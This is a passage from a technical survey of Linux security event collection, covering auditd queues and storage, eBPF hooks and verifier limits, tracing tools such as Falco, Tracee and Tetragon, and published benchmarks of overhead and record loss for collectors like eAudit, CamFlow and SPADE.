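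The command `auditctl -s` shows the queue's current length and the number of lost records. Newer kernels also keep a running total of the time system calls have spent waiting for space in the queue. Grubb, in *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, suggests resetting this total after changing the queue size or wait time, to see whether waiting starts again. If the total rises while the lost counter stays the same, logging is slowing programs but the queue is not losing records. If the lost counter rises, the log has gaps. The counter does not identify the missing records, so an investigator cannot tell whether they described routine file access or the attack.

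Congestion in the netlink socket can make a full queue worse. Version 4.2 of the audit tools, released in July 2026, includes a fix. Grubb (2026) urged Linux distributions to add it to their older releases because, when the backlog fills, it stops the kernel from entering a state that is hard to recover from. AlmaLinux's package changelog, *audit* (2026), links the congestion to heavy file-system activity. Version 4.2 also began rejecting some systemd messages because the command name in them was longer than 15 characters. Version 4.2.1 shortens the name and accepts the message.

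### Storage, forwarding and locking

A slow disk or a lengthy task in auditd can also fill the kernel's queue. Auditd does not read new records while it renames old log files to make room for a new one, so Grubb's manual recommends a higher backlog limit on machines that keep many files. An administrator can have auditd run a script when a log file reaches its maximum size, but logging stops until the script tells auditd to resume. Grubb reports in *audit-4.1.4 released* that auditd no longer blocks while handling disk space alerts in this version.

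auditd can respond when free disk space falls to an early warning level, when it falls to an emergency level, and when the disk is full. The possible responses include sending a warning, deleting the oldest logs, suspending logging and halting the machine, though auditd no longer supports halting at the early warning level. Suspending logging keeps the machine available but leaves a gap in the record. For sites that must deny access when they cannot record it, the manual suggests keeping the log on a separate disk partition and either halting the machine or restricting it to its console when that partition is full.

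Linux holds recent writes in memory, so a record written to the file does not reach the disk immediately. By default, auditd starts a transfer to disk after a set number of records and does not wait for it to finish. A power failure can therefore destroy the latest records. The sync setting forces each write to the disk but is slower.

Auditd passes events to plugins through another queue, which holds 2,000 events by default. If a plugin cannot keep up and this queue overflows, auditd loses the event it was trying to pass on. A detector that runs as a plugin can therefore miss an event that is in the log file, and the kernel's lost counter will not include it.

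An administrator forwards records from one machine to another by running a plugin on the first, which sends them to auditd on the second. Someone who takes over the first machine cannot erase the records it has already sent. Two settings make the combined log easier to read. One adds the machine's name to each event, which auditd does not do by default. The other, the "enriched" format, translates numbers such as user IDs into names before the records are sent, since user 1000 may be a different person on each machine.

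The connection between the two machines is unencrypted by default. Administrators can encrypt it with Kerberos, an authentication system, or, since version 4.2, with TLS, the encryption used for secure websites. The TLS option uses secret keys that the administrator installs on the machines in advance, and does not accept certificates.

An intruder with administrator rights could otherwise delete the audit rules, so the command `auditctl -e 2` locks the configuration until the machine restarts. The kernel rejects and logs any attempt to change it. Administrators put this command at the end of the rules file so that everything else loads first. If a rule then floods the log, they have to restart the machine to remove it. The lock does not protect log files already on the disk, and forwarding is the better defence for those.

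### Containers

Containers share the host's kernel, so they share its single set of audit rules, its main queue and its connection to auditd. A busy container can fill the queue for all the others. Rules can select events by user, process, session or program, but Grubb's manual lists no field for a container. An auditd running inside a container cannot simply collect that container's events. The manual suggests turning off local events there and using auditd only to gather records from other machines.

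File rules are hard to apply to containers because each container has its own view of the file system. A rule for /etc/app.conf loaded on the host refers to the host's file, not to a container's file with the same path. A rule for a directory also does not automatically cover a file system that is later mounted (attached) below it, and containers usually mount their file systems when they start. The administrator can extend the rule to the new mount with the -q option. The two manuals disagree about file systems that were already mounted when the rule was loaded. *auditctl(8)* says that the kernel includes them automatically, but *audit.rules(7)* says that the rule stops at any mount point.

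Login user IDs are also less useful in containers. If a service that started at boot creates the containers, the processes inside have no login user ID, even if a logged-in user requested the container, so the program-start rule above would ignore all of them. Administrators can protect login IDs from tampering by making them unchangeable once set, but *auditctl(8)* warns that this causes problems in some containers. For example, a container with its own login service may need to assign a new ID to a process that has already inherited one.

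Part of the difficulty with paths is that the audit context keeps the process's working directory but not its root directory, where absolute paths begin. A container normally has a different root from the host. Torvalds (2026), the creator of Linux, called the audit code "historical and broken" because it always assumes a single root for the whole machine.

Torvalds was objecting to a proposed change that would have reduced the overhead of storing the working directory. *vfs fs_struct* (Brauner, 2026) explains that when many processes share a working directory and constantly open and close files, they compete to update the same counter, which can noticeably slow machines with many processors. The change also made general file-system code treat the working directory differently from the root. Torvalds delayed it and suggested that the audit context instead refer to the kernel structure that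 contains both directories. Moore (2026) thought this was worth trying, and wrote that the audit subsystem mostly works and solves real problems, but that "the design is awful and the implementation is worse", and that a replacement was progressing very slowly.

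## How eBPF programs and tracers collect events

The audit subsystem's fields and filters are part of the kernel's source code, so a security company that wants to record the container behind each event, for example, has to persuade kernel developers to add a field. With eBPF, the company can instead load its own small programs into a running kernel and decide what they record. The name is short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, after an older system for selecting network packets. Linux has included eBPF since version 3.18, released in December 2014, and most newer collectors use it. Others use kernel modules or ptrace, an interface for debuggers.

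### Loading and checking a program

Developers usually write eBPF programs in a restricted form of C. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how this source code becomes a program running in the kernel. A compiler turns the source into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual processor with 11 registers, each holding one value. A user-space loader passes the bytecode to the kernel through the bpf system call. The kernel's verifier rejects the bytecode if it cannot establish that the program is safe. Otherwise, the kernel translates the bytecode into the real processor's instructions and gives the loader a file descriptor for the program. The loader then attaches the program to a hook, and the kernel runs it every time execution reaches that point.

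The verifier exists because a mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine. It first traces the possible jumps between instructions and rejects programs with unreachable code. It then simulates each path through the program, tracking whether each register holds a number or a pointer and what values a number could have. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program tests whether a number is greater than 8. The verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test is true and a maximum of 8 on the branch where it is false. A program can use a number as a position in a 16-byte array only if an earlier test has limited it to between 0 and 15.

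The verifier also requires the program to finish and to release any memory or locks it takes. Early versions of the verifier rejected all loops, but newer ones accept a loop if they can prove that it ends. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier examines at most 1 million instructions across all paths, and a program has only 512 bytes of stack, its temporary working memory. Such limits affect what a collector can record. eAudit, an eBPF-based collector by Sekar and colleagues, keeps at most 32 arguments of an execve call because the verifier rejected a version that recorded more.

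An eBPF program that passes the verifier can still produce a wrong log. The verifier checks that a memory read is safe, but it cannot check whether that memory holds the file name the developer wanted.

The kernel normally detaches a program when the last file descriptor for its attachment closes, so collection stops if the collector crashes. A developer can "pin" the attachment in a special file system to keep it in place, but a running process must still read the records.

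### From a file open to a record

The following script records each openat call on the machine. It is written for bpftrace, a tool that compiles short scripts into eBPF programs:

```
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_openat
{
    @name[tid] = str(args.filename);
}

tracepoint:syscalls:sys_exit_openat
{
    printf("%d %s %d\n", pid, @name[tid], args.ret);
    delete(@name[tid]);
}
```

The kernel runs the script's top program when an openat call begins and the bottom one when it ends. When fetch.py opened its configuration file in the earlier example, the top program would have copied "settings.ini" into @name under the ID of the calling thread. The bottom program would have looked up that ID and printed `2151 settings.ini 3`, which gives the process, the file and the new descriptor. If a thread was already waiting inside openat when the script started, the line printed for that call has no file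 name.

@name is a map, a table in kernel memory that keeps data from one run of a program to the next. Programs on all processors can share a map, or each processor can have its own copy, which is faster because it needs no locking. A collector has to delete entries it no longer needs, as the script does in its last line, or the map will eventually fill. eAudit uses a type of map that discards the least recently used entries when it needs space.

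Collectors usually send their records to user space through a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that the kernel reuses from the beginning when it reaches the end. A program reserves space for a record, fills it in and then commits it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* explains. The reader receives records in the order programs reserved space for them, so one unfinished record holds back all those behind it, even if they are complete.

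All processors share one ring buffer. The older perf buffer has a separate queue for each processor, so if a process starts on one processor and ends on another, the reader may receive the end event before the start event. One queue can also overflow while the others are nearly empty.

If the ring buffer is full, the reservation fails immediately. The monitored process continues and the record is lost, whereas the audit subsystem by default makes the process wait for space in the audit queue. The kernel's counter of lost audit records does not include these losses. A collector can count failed reservations in a map, but only if its developer added code to do so.

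eAudit avoids writing to the shared buffer at every system call. Each processor first gathers about 100 calls in a small cache of its own, then sends them together. This prevents losses on busy machines, but the records stay exposed in memory for longer. For calls with serious security consequences, such as execve and kill, eAudit therefore sends one record at entry and another at exit, so that the first reaches storage sooner. For most others it waits until the call ends and sends a single record.

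### Four kinds of hook

A tracepoint is a marker that kernel developers placed in the source code at an event, such as the start of a system call or the creation of a process. It passes a fixed set of fields to the eBPF program. Other hooks need no marker. A kprobe can interrupt almost any kernel function by replacing one of the function's instructions with a breakpoint, and a kretprobe interrupts the function when it returns. Fentry and fexit programs also run at the start and end of functions. They are faster because the kernel jumps to them directly, from space the compiler left for this purpose, instead of using a breakpoint.

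The kernel calls hooks in the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework to check whether security modules such as SELinux allow an operation. An eBPF program at an LSM hook can record the request, refuse it, or both. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives an example program that runs when a process tries to change the permissions of part of its memory. It refuses the change if that part is in the heap, where programs keep most of their working data.

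| Hook | What the program sees | Change between long-term kernel releases | Can it tell whether the operation was allowed? | First Linux version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fields chosen by kernel developers | Up to 5% removed, 16% altered | At system-call exit, from the return value | 4.7 |
| kprobe, kretprobe | Arguments or return value of almost any kernel function | Up to 10% of functions removed, 6% altered | From the return value | 4.1 |
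| fentry, fexit | Similar to kprobes | Same functions, same changes | From the return value, with fexit | 5.5 |
| LSM hook | The operation and the objects involved, such as a file | 2% removed on average | Yes, if the program runs last | 5.7 |

The version numbers come from Houssel and colleagues, who rate tracepoints as stable. But according to the kernel's own documentation, tracepoints depend on internal details of the kernel, and eBPF programs must adapt when the tracepoints change. *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 25 Ubuntu kernels covering 17 versions and eight years. The rates of change come from this comparison and support the documentation.

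When a hook disappears, the loader usually reports an error. This happened to biotop, a tool that measures disk activity, after developers reorganised two functions during work on Linux 5.16. Fully repairing the tool took about two years because the kernel first needed new tracepoints.

Other changes produce no error. If a function gains a new first argument, an old kprobe program may record a meaningless number instead of the value it was written to read. The compiler can also inline a short function, copying its code into some of the places that call it. A program attached to the original function then misses the calls from those places. Zhong and colleagues give the example of vfs_fsync, which ensures that a file's data has reached the disk. The compiler had inlined it in the fsync system call but not in the kernel's asynchronous file code, so a kprobe on vfs_fsync recorded some of these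 operations and missed others. In the kernels they studied, 9 to 11 per cent of functions were inlined in some places but not others.

Developers handle part of the problem with CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere"). A CO-RE program includes a description of the kernel structures it reads, and the loader adjusts each field's offset to match the running kernel, but CO-RE cannot find a renamed function. *uringscope* (2026), a tool for monitoring io_uring, therefore includes alternative programs for the tracepoints that changed between Linux 5.15 and 6.17. If a tracepoint is missing, the tool loses one feature but still loads.

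Hooks on system calls avoid much of this trouble because Linux keeps the calls stable for applications. The set of calls still differs between processor architectures. Linux on arm64 has no open or chmod call, only newer equivalents such as openat. On several architectures, including x86, the kernel's standard tracing also leaves out system calls made by 32-bit programs.

### Learning whether the operation went ahead

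A program can read a system call's arguments when the call starts, but the return value is available only when it ends, and the exit tracepoint does not supply the file name. The bpftrace script therefore needed two programs and a map. A collector that used only the entry hook could not exclude refused opens from a provenance graph. Adding the second hook roughly doubles the work for each event.

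Hooks on the functions that call the security modules have the same problem. A kprobe at the start of such a function runs before the modules have returned a decision, so capturing that decision requires a second probe at the function's return.

An LSM program can avoid this if it runs last. The kernel calls the security modules in order and stops at the first refusal, so the last program runs only when every earlier module has allowed the operation. It also has access to the operation's details. Houssel and colleagues consider this the best arrangement for provenance graphs because a single program supplies both the arguments and the decision.

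An LSM program is less suitable for recording attempts. If another module refuses an operation, an LSM program that runs last never runs. Linux also checks a file's ordinary permissions before it consults the modules, so the failed attempt to read sshd_config that Red Hat's documentation decodes would not have reached an LSM program. An operation that the modules allow may still fail, for example when a remote server refuses a connection. Investigators therefore still need the system call's return value to identify blocked attempts or final results.

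File names and network addresses start in the calling process's memory, and the kernel copies them into its own before acting on them. LSM hooks run after this copy, so a collector can read more reliable arguments there than at system-call entry.

LSM hooks also don't cover every way that data can move. Researchers who checked Linux 4.3 found that some transfers through pipes and shared memory did not reach a hook, and kernel developers have since added only some of the missing hooks. The hooks may also be unavailable to eBPF programs. Sekar and colleagues used system-call tracepoints for eAudit because some distributions, including Ubuntu at the time, did not let eBPF programs attach to LSM hooks by default, and operators of production machines seldom want to rebuild their kernels.

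### Three places to filter

A server may run dozens of containers, but an investigator may need events from only one. A collector can select those events before its eBPF program runs, inside the program, or afterwards in user space.

Filtering before a program runs relies on control groups, or cgroups, which Linux uses to manage sets of processes together. Docker, Podman and similar tools give each container its own cgroup. Since Linux 6.0, a loader can attach an LSM program to one cgroup, and the kernel then runs it only for processes in that cgroup. Programs on the other three kinds of hook run for every process, so they have to compare the current cgroup's ID with the target cgroup's ID and stop if the two differ. If the filtering happens in user space instead, the program also writes a record for every process, and the collector discards the unwanted ones later.

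Houssel and colleagues compared these methods by running the same workload in two containers and tracing only one. When attached to the cgroup, the eBPF program ran only for the traced container. When the program did the filtering itself, it ran for both containers but wrote records only for the traced one. When filtering happened afterwards, the program ran for both and wrote twice as many records as necessary. Overhead was lowest with cgroup attachment and highest with filtering afterwards.

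The choice of hook also filters events. To record new files, a collector can check every open call for the file-creation flag, or it can use an LSM hook that the kernel calls only when it creates a file. The file workload in the same study opened each file once to create it and once to read it, so programs attached to the system calls ran twice as often as the LSM program.

One advantage of late filtering is that investigators can change what they look for after the events are recorded. If a container sends a request to a service on the host, the service's actions occur outside the container's cgroup. A collector attached to that cgroup misses them, but an investigator with a log of the whole machine can still find them.

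### ptrace and kernel modules

The strace tool, which produced the earlier list of system calls made by cat, uses ptrace, a system call that lets one process control another. The kernel pauses the traced process at the beginning and end of each system call and wakes strace, which reads the arguments or the result and tells the kernel to resume the process. The processor has to switch between the two processes every time, so programs that make many system calls become much slower.

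Strace also follows only the processes it has attached to and, optionally, their children. A process can have only one tracer, so strace and a debugger cannot both attach to it. But ptrace does not require control of the host. Serverless platforms run customers' code in containers on machines that the provider manages, so customers normally cannot load anything into the kernel. Alastor, a research system for investigating attacks on these platforms, therefore collects events with strace.

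A kernel module is ordinary compiled code that an administrator loads into the kernel, with access to everything there. LTTng, a long-established tracing tool, collects kernel events this way. A module can use the same tracepoints and kprobes as an eBPF program, without the verifier's limits. However, nothing checks its memory accesses, so a bug can corrupt the kernel's data or crash the machine. Developers also have to build the module separately for each kernel version, because kernel functions and structures change between releases.

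Kernel modules remain useful on machines whose kernels are too old for the necessary eBPF features. Outflank's *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* reports that many vendors offer at least two versions of their Linux agents for this reason. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is the usual name for commercial products that collect events from computers and look for attacks.

### Falco, Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon

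These four open-source tools all combine a part that runs in the kernel with a larger program in user space. They differ mainly in which hooks they use and how much selection they do in the kernel:

| Tool | Hooks | Selecting one container's events |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | System calls, plus other kernel events such as page faults | In user space |
| Falco | Shares Sysdig's capture code | In user space, through its rules |
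| Tracee | All four kinds, chosen in advance by its developers | Inside the eBPF program |
| Tetragon | LSM hooks, kprobes, tracepoints and functions in ordinary programs | Inside the eBPF program |

Sysdig began as a troubleshooting tool and records a broad range of system calls so that users can search them later. The company behind it also created Falco, which checks the same stream of events against written rules and raises alarms. The kernel component they share has been implemented both as a kernel module and as eBPF programs. Their shared user-space code keeps a table of processes and their open file descriptors, so a read from descriptor 3 can be shown with the file's name.

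Tracee comes with eBPF programs for particular security events, such as the loading of a kernel module, and users choose among them. It can filter by process, user or container before it writes a record. Tetragon leaves more of the choice to administrators, who write a policy naming the kernel functions and arguments of interest. Tetragon then sets up eBPF programs to match. A policy might cover only one program's access to one directory. Both tools can also label events with the pod they came from, which is a group of containers that the Kubernetes management system runs together.

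A tool that uses a wider range of hooks depends more on kernel internals. Tracee relied on 67 kernel functions when Zhong and colleagues examined it. Fourteen were missing from at least one kernel in the study, and the compiler had inlined 14 in some places but not others. Not all of these mismatches are faults, because a tool can include a substitute for other kernel versions.

### Microsoft's move from auditd to eBPF

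Outflank, a security-testing company, examined popular commercial agents on a 2024 Linux system and found none that used auditd by default. All of them recorded program starts through the same tracepoint, but their coverage of other events varied. For example, only some appeared to record forks. A log without forks omits any process that copies itself and never loads a new program.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a large commercial security product, used to take its additional Linux events from auditd. Microsoft made eBPF the default source in version 101.23082.0006 and stopped supporting auditd as a source in version 101.2408.0000. The company says eBPF uses less memory and processor time, handles more events and reduces the overhead of monitoring files as programs open and read them, but it publishes no measurements with these claims.

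Another reason was that the audit subsystem has a single set of rules, so Defender had to add its own to those that administrators and other products had loaded. This could cause conflicts and fill the audit log with events that only Defender needed. Its eBPF programs need no audit rules. On machines where an administrator had locked the audit configuration, Defender's old rules stayed in force until the next restart.

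The change also made Defender depend on the kernel version. Where eBPF is unavailable, Defender falls back on a simpler source that reports when processes start and end but not when they rename or delete files or use sockets. Two machines with the same version of Defender can therefore send quite different logs. Microsoft also warns that enabling eBPF can hang or crash one kernel used with Oracle Linux 8.8, and may crash Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.1 when it runs SAP's business software. The verifier checks eBPF programs but not the kernel code that runs them, so a program that passes can still trigger a bug in the kernel.

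## Slowdown, lost records and log volume on ordinary workloads

Microsoft gave no figures for the resources Defender saved when it stopped using auditd, but researchers have measured several Linux collectors. Collection uses processor time and may delay the programs it records. A collector that falls behind may lose records, and the records it keeps fill up disks. A collector that drops most of its records does less work, so it can appear to have low overhead. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of records lost in the same run.

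### Four collectors on two workloads

Before presenting eAudit, Sekar and colleagues tested auditd, sysdig and two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, which build provenance graphs from LSM hooks. They set auditd and sysdig to record all 80 system calls on their list. They also tried every setting that might affect performance and kept the best ones.

One workload, postmark, imitates a mail server's use of files. The other, shbm, is a shell script that repeatedly starts the small program echo. Both make a number of calls of each type that is known in advance, so missing records can be counted. Both ran on a single thread of a two-core machine to avoid overloading the collectors.

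With postmark running at full speed, CamFlow lost the records of about 66 per cent of file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF lost about 98 per cent. The researchers then added pauses to the workloads to find a speed each collector could handle. ProvBPF captured a significant share of the operations only after a slowdown of roughly a hundredfold, so they left it out of the remaining tests. Auditd lost nothing even without pauses, apparently because it made the programs wait until it caught up. With auditd running, shbm took about 5 times as long and postmark about 8 times.

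Sekar and colleagues defined overhead as the collector's processor time divided by the workload's own processor time. They measured it with pauses long enough to keep losses below 10 per cent. Each cell with two figures gives postmark first and shbm second:

| Collector | Slowdown at which it kept up | Overhead in processor time | Log from three minutes of postmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | About 3× for both | 165%, 131% | 9 GB |
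| auditd | 8×, 5× | 654%, 359% | 26 GB |
| CamFlow | 16×, 8× | 362%, 583% | 41 GB |

An overhead of 654 per cent means auditd and its kernel thread used about six and a half times as much processor time as postmark did. The pauses make a large difference to CamFlow's measured overhead. In a later test without them, on a faster machine, its overhead on postmark was only 50 per cent. The researchers consider this an underestimate because CamFlow was losing so many events.

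### Gigabytes per day

Sysdig's 9 GB in three minutes would become 4,320 GB if postmark ran all day. Sekar and colleagues assumed that a real machine would average a tenth of that rate, or 432 GB a day, hence their estimate of over 400 GB per machine per day. The same calculation gives about 1,250 GB a day for auditd and 1,970 GB for CamFlow.

The assumption of a tenth is the weak point. A sysdig record of a postmark call takes 175 bytes on average, so 432 GB a day is about 29,000 recorded calls a second. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, counted about 15,000 file calls a second while an eight-core virtual machine compiled LLVM, a large set of programming tools, and about 4,300 during a test of the web framework Django. Few machines are likely to sustain 29,000 calls a second for a whole day, though a busy file server might.

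A more general estimate multiplies the number of calls per second by the bytes per call and the 86,400 seconds in a day. For a machine that averages 1,000 recorded calls a second, the postmark record sizes give:

| Collector | Bytes per call | Log per day |
|---|---|---|
| auditd | 850 | 73 GB |
| Sysdig | 175 | 15 GB |
| eAudit | 17 | 1.5 GB |

All three record the same information about each call and differ only in how they encode it. Storage needs also depend on how long an organisation keeps its logs, which may be a long time because some intrusions are discovered only after months. At auditd's rate, six months of logs from this machine would take about 13 terabytes before compression.

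### Records still in memory

An intruder can destroy records that a collector still holds in memory. To measure how many could be lost this way, Sekar and colleagues killed the workload at a random moment, noted the length of the log, and counted the records that the collector then wrote from memory. They averaged the counts over ten repetitions.

On postmark, sysdig had a backlog of about 52,000 records, auditd 79,000 and CamFlow 435,000. On shbm, the backlogs were 70,000, 88,000 and 280,000. The researchers estimate that such a backlog approaches a second's worth of activity. That is long enough for an automated attack to succeed and then erase the records of how it did so. Larger buffers can reduce the number of lost records, but they make this problem worse because more records can be waiting when the attack succeeds.

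### How eAudit reduces these costs

eAudit's first saving is in the size of its records. It identifies the type of event with a single byte and stores small numbers, such as most file descriptors, in one byte instead of eight. It includes only the last three bytes of each timestamp and writes the other five separately when they change, about every 16 milliseconds. To isolate the effect of size, Sekar and colleagues padded the records with up to 160 useless bytes. When postmark used one or two cores, this increased the overhead by less than half. When it used 12, overhead rose about elevenfold, and at the largest sizes eAudit began to lose records.

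The second saving comes from the small cache on each processor, the first of eAudit's two levels of buffer. On the 12-core test machine, adding a message to the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that reads it took another 2.9. If eAudit did both for every call, the 3.7 microseconds would limit it to about 270,000 calls a second. Instead it adds one message per 100 calls and wakes the reader once per eight messages, so the average cost is

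0.8 ÷ 100 + 2.9 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds per call.

eAudit lost up to 60 per cent of records on some workloads when it ran without the first level of buffer. It lost none when each message held at least 18 calls, so the default of 100 leaves a margin.

The extra exposure that batching causes can be calculated. Let *N* be the number of processors, *p* the calls per message and *w* the messages per wake-up. Each processor may hold up to *p* calls, and up to *w* messages may be waiting in the ring buffer, so at most (*N* + *w*)*p* calls are exposed. With 12 processors and the default settings, that is 2,000. If *q* is the time to add a message and *s* the time to wake the reader, the buffering cost per call is (*q* + *s*/*w*)/*p*. Multiplying cost by exposure cancels *p*:

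(*q* + *s*/*w*)(*N* + *w*) = *qN* + *s* + *qw* + *sN*/*w*.

Only the last two terms depend on *w*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best value is *w* = √(*Ns*/*q*), or about 7 on this machine. The curve is nearly flat between 5 and 10, so eAudit can use 8 on every machine without measuring each one first.

The third part of the design gives every system call a weight. When the total weight of the calls in a processor's buffer reaches a threshold, eAudit sends the contents at once. By default, a single call that starts a program, changes a user ID or interferes with another process is enough to reach the threshold. Calls that create processes or rename files weigh an eighth as much, and reads and writes weigh far less. Nothing stays in the first buffer for more than about 16 milliseconds.

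Sekar and colleagues ran seven workloads on 1 to 12 cores. eAudit lost no records, even from a program that made about 17 million system calls a second. Sysdig lost over 95 per cent of records in the worst case but almost none while compiling the Linux kernel, which involves more calculation and fewer system calls. Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share even during compilation, although their developers may not have intended them to log every call.

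eAudit's processor time averaged 3.1 per cent of the workload's. The time that users had to wait increased more, by about 18 per cent on average, or 5.8 per cent without the three workloads designed to make calls as fast as possible. Its logs were about 11 times smaller than sysdig's, or 6 times smaller after compression. The average number of records exposed in memory was 426 on one core and 1,007 on 12, compared with 35,000 and 188,000 for sysdig. Fewer than ten of eAudit's were from the two most heavily weighted groups of calls.

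Sekar and colleagues, who developed eAudit, obtained these results on machines with at most 12 cores. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* reports that eAudit lost up to 4.9 per cent of its log data when the same workloads ran with 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 cores. The developers had anticipated that larger processors might require further changes to eAudit, such as several ring buffers.

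### What each hook and filter costs

eAudit attaches to tracepoints at the start and end of system calls. Houssel and colleagues measured what other hooks would cost, using a 24-core machine and three workloads in Docker containers. One made 50,000 web connections, another wrote 50,000 files and the third ran echo 50,000 times. The eBPF programs recorded one type of event in each: accepting a connection, creating a file or creating a process. Overhead here means the increase in processor time over the same workload without tracing, averaged over ten runs.

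| Where the eBPF program runs | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call, entry only: fentry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| System call, entry only: tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| System call, entry only: kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Security check, entry only: fentry | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Security check, entry only: kprobe | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| Security check, entry and exit: fentry and fexit | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
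| Security check, entry and exit: kprobe and kretprobe | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
| LSM hook, one program | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

With entry hooks alone, fentry programs had the lowest overhead in both places. But excluding refused operations also requires an exit hook, which nearly doubled fentry's overhead on the process workload. An LSM program that runs last needs no second hook, so it recorded only permitted operations with the least overhead. Its overhead was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of the fentry and fexit pair on files, but only 0.3 points lower on connections.

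The type of event affected overhead more than the hook did. Recording file creation added at least 7 per cent with every method, while recording either of the other two events added at most about 2 per cent. Houssel and colleagues attribute this to reading file arguments and to slow kernel functions used to create a file. Each test recorded only one type of event, so the table does not show the overhead of a collector that logs 80 system calls.

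Most system calls have arguments that a collector can read more reliably at an LSM hook. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one pointer into the program's own memory, where the value can change after a collector reads it but before the kernel uses it.

The researchers' two-container comparison of filtering methods gave these overheads:

| Program and filter | Network | File | Process |
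|---|---|---|---|
| LSM, attached to the container's cgroup | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| LSM, filtering inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| LSM, filtering afterwards in user space | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |
| fentry, filtering inside the program | 0.81% | 8.43% | 0.57% |

Filtering afterwards added more than three times as much overhead as cgroup attachment on the process workload. The test included only one unwanted container, so these figures probably understate the benefit of cgroup attachment on a server that runs dozens.

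### Whole systems compared

Houssel and colleagues also tested five complete systems with their default settings, each in its own Fedora 35 virtual machine. For each workload, they estimated losses by choosing a type of event whose true count they knew, such as the 50,000 process creations in the echo test, and checking how many each system had recorded.

eAudit lost none of these events in any workload. Its processor-time overhead was 5.9 per cent on the network workload and 12 per cent on the file workload. The other four systems, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, lost 90 to 100 per cent in most workloads. ConProv lost more than 97 per cent even though it monitors only nine places in the kernel. CamFlow had the highest overhead, 55 per cent on the network workload and 45 per cent on files, and still lost about 95 per cent of the events in both. On the process workload it lost none.

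eAudit had an easier task, because it writes a stream of system calls and leaves any graph for later. The others build the graph as they collect, and none of them combined low overhead with complete records. Separating the two jobs therefore looks sensible, but someone must still build the graph from eAudit's output, and the comparison does not include that cost.

Counting one type of event is a rough measure of loss. CamFlow recorded every process creation, but that is little evidence that it also kept every file access. Graph size is no better a measure. CamFlow represents a file, its inode and its path as separate points, so its graph of the file workload had 192,000 points even though CamFlow had lost 96 per cent of the events.

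### Why the auditd results disagree

SPADE, which takes its events from auditd, lost 91 to 99 per cent of them in tests by Houssel and colleagues and added 13.4 per cent processor-time overhead on the process workload. Sekar and colleagues found that auditd lost no events but caused a fivefold slowdown on the same kind of workload, a script that repeatedly starts echo.

The overhead figures may differ partly because the groups measured overhead differently. A process that sleeps until the audit queue has space uses almost no processor time, so the workload could have slowed by much more than the 13.4 per cent increase in processor time. Sekar and colleagues also counted the processor time of auditd itself. If the later figure covers only the workload's own processes, it leaves out most of that time. But the choice of overhead measure cannot explain why one group lost nearly all of its events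 and the other lost none.

Queue settings could explain it, since a full queue slows programs down if the wait time is long and loses records if the wait time is zero. This may also be why *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) classes Linux audit among the collectors that drop records to protect performance. Two developers got different results from the same deliberately extreme test when they used different settings. Wright (2005), in the mailing-list message *Fw*, had always lost records with a queue of 64 records. Grubb ran the test for hours without loss, using a queue of 1,024 and a higher priority for auditd.

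The usual defaults favour waiting over losing records. According to Elastic's *Linux detection engineering with auditd*, the standard rules file sets a queue limit of 8,192 records and a wait time of 60 seconds. Houssel and colleagues kept each system's defaults, while Sekar and colleagues chose the settings that performed best. Neither group states its queue limit or wait time, and SPADE may change these settings when it loads its own rules.

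The SPADE layer is a more likely cause. SPADE receives events through an auditd plugin, according to SPADE's *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*, so they pass through auditd's second queue before SPADE converts them into a graph. If SPADE falls behind, events can be lost from that queue without slowing the monitored programs. This would produce high losses at a modest overhead even if auditd's own log file were complete. Only Houssel and colleagues' method would detect such losses, because they counted what each system finally recorded, whereas Sekar and colleagues counted events in the log.

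By default, SPADE ignores the activity of the user it runs as, so it would have missed a workload that ran under the same account. But that should have removed every event rather than 91 to 99 per cent, unless the remaining events came from other programs. SPADE also skips individual reads and writes by default, which would reduce the load and cannot explain missing process creations.

The choice of workload explains little, since both groups ran postmark and the echo script. The machines may matter more. CamFlow recorded every process creation on the 24-core machine, but on the two-core machine it captured all of the script's program starts only with an eightfold slowdown.

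*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* reports a third measurement, made with 16 threads, in which QuickLog2, another system based on auditd, lost 90 to 98 per cent of its log data on six workloads and 31 per cent while compiling the kernel. QuickLog2 also adds a cryptographic signature to the logs inside the kernel, so both of the high-loss results come from systems that add work to auditd. The only test of auditd alone used a single thread.

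The papers do not settle the question. Researchers could settle it in one run by comparing the kernel's counter of lost records, the events in auditd's log file and the events in SPADE's graph. Until they do, the figure of 91 to 99 per cent applies only to SPADE in one configuration and can't be taken as auditd's loss rate.

### Keeping records during overload

As with the audit queue, one very busy program can make any of these collectors lose records about other programs. The busy program might be an ordinary backup or one that an attacker has made busy on purpose. Jiang and colleagues describe how the collector must then either drop records or take more processor time from every program.

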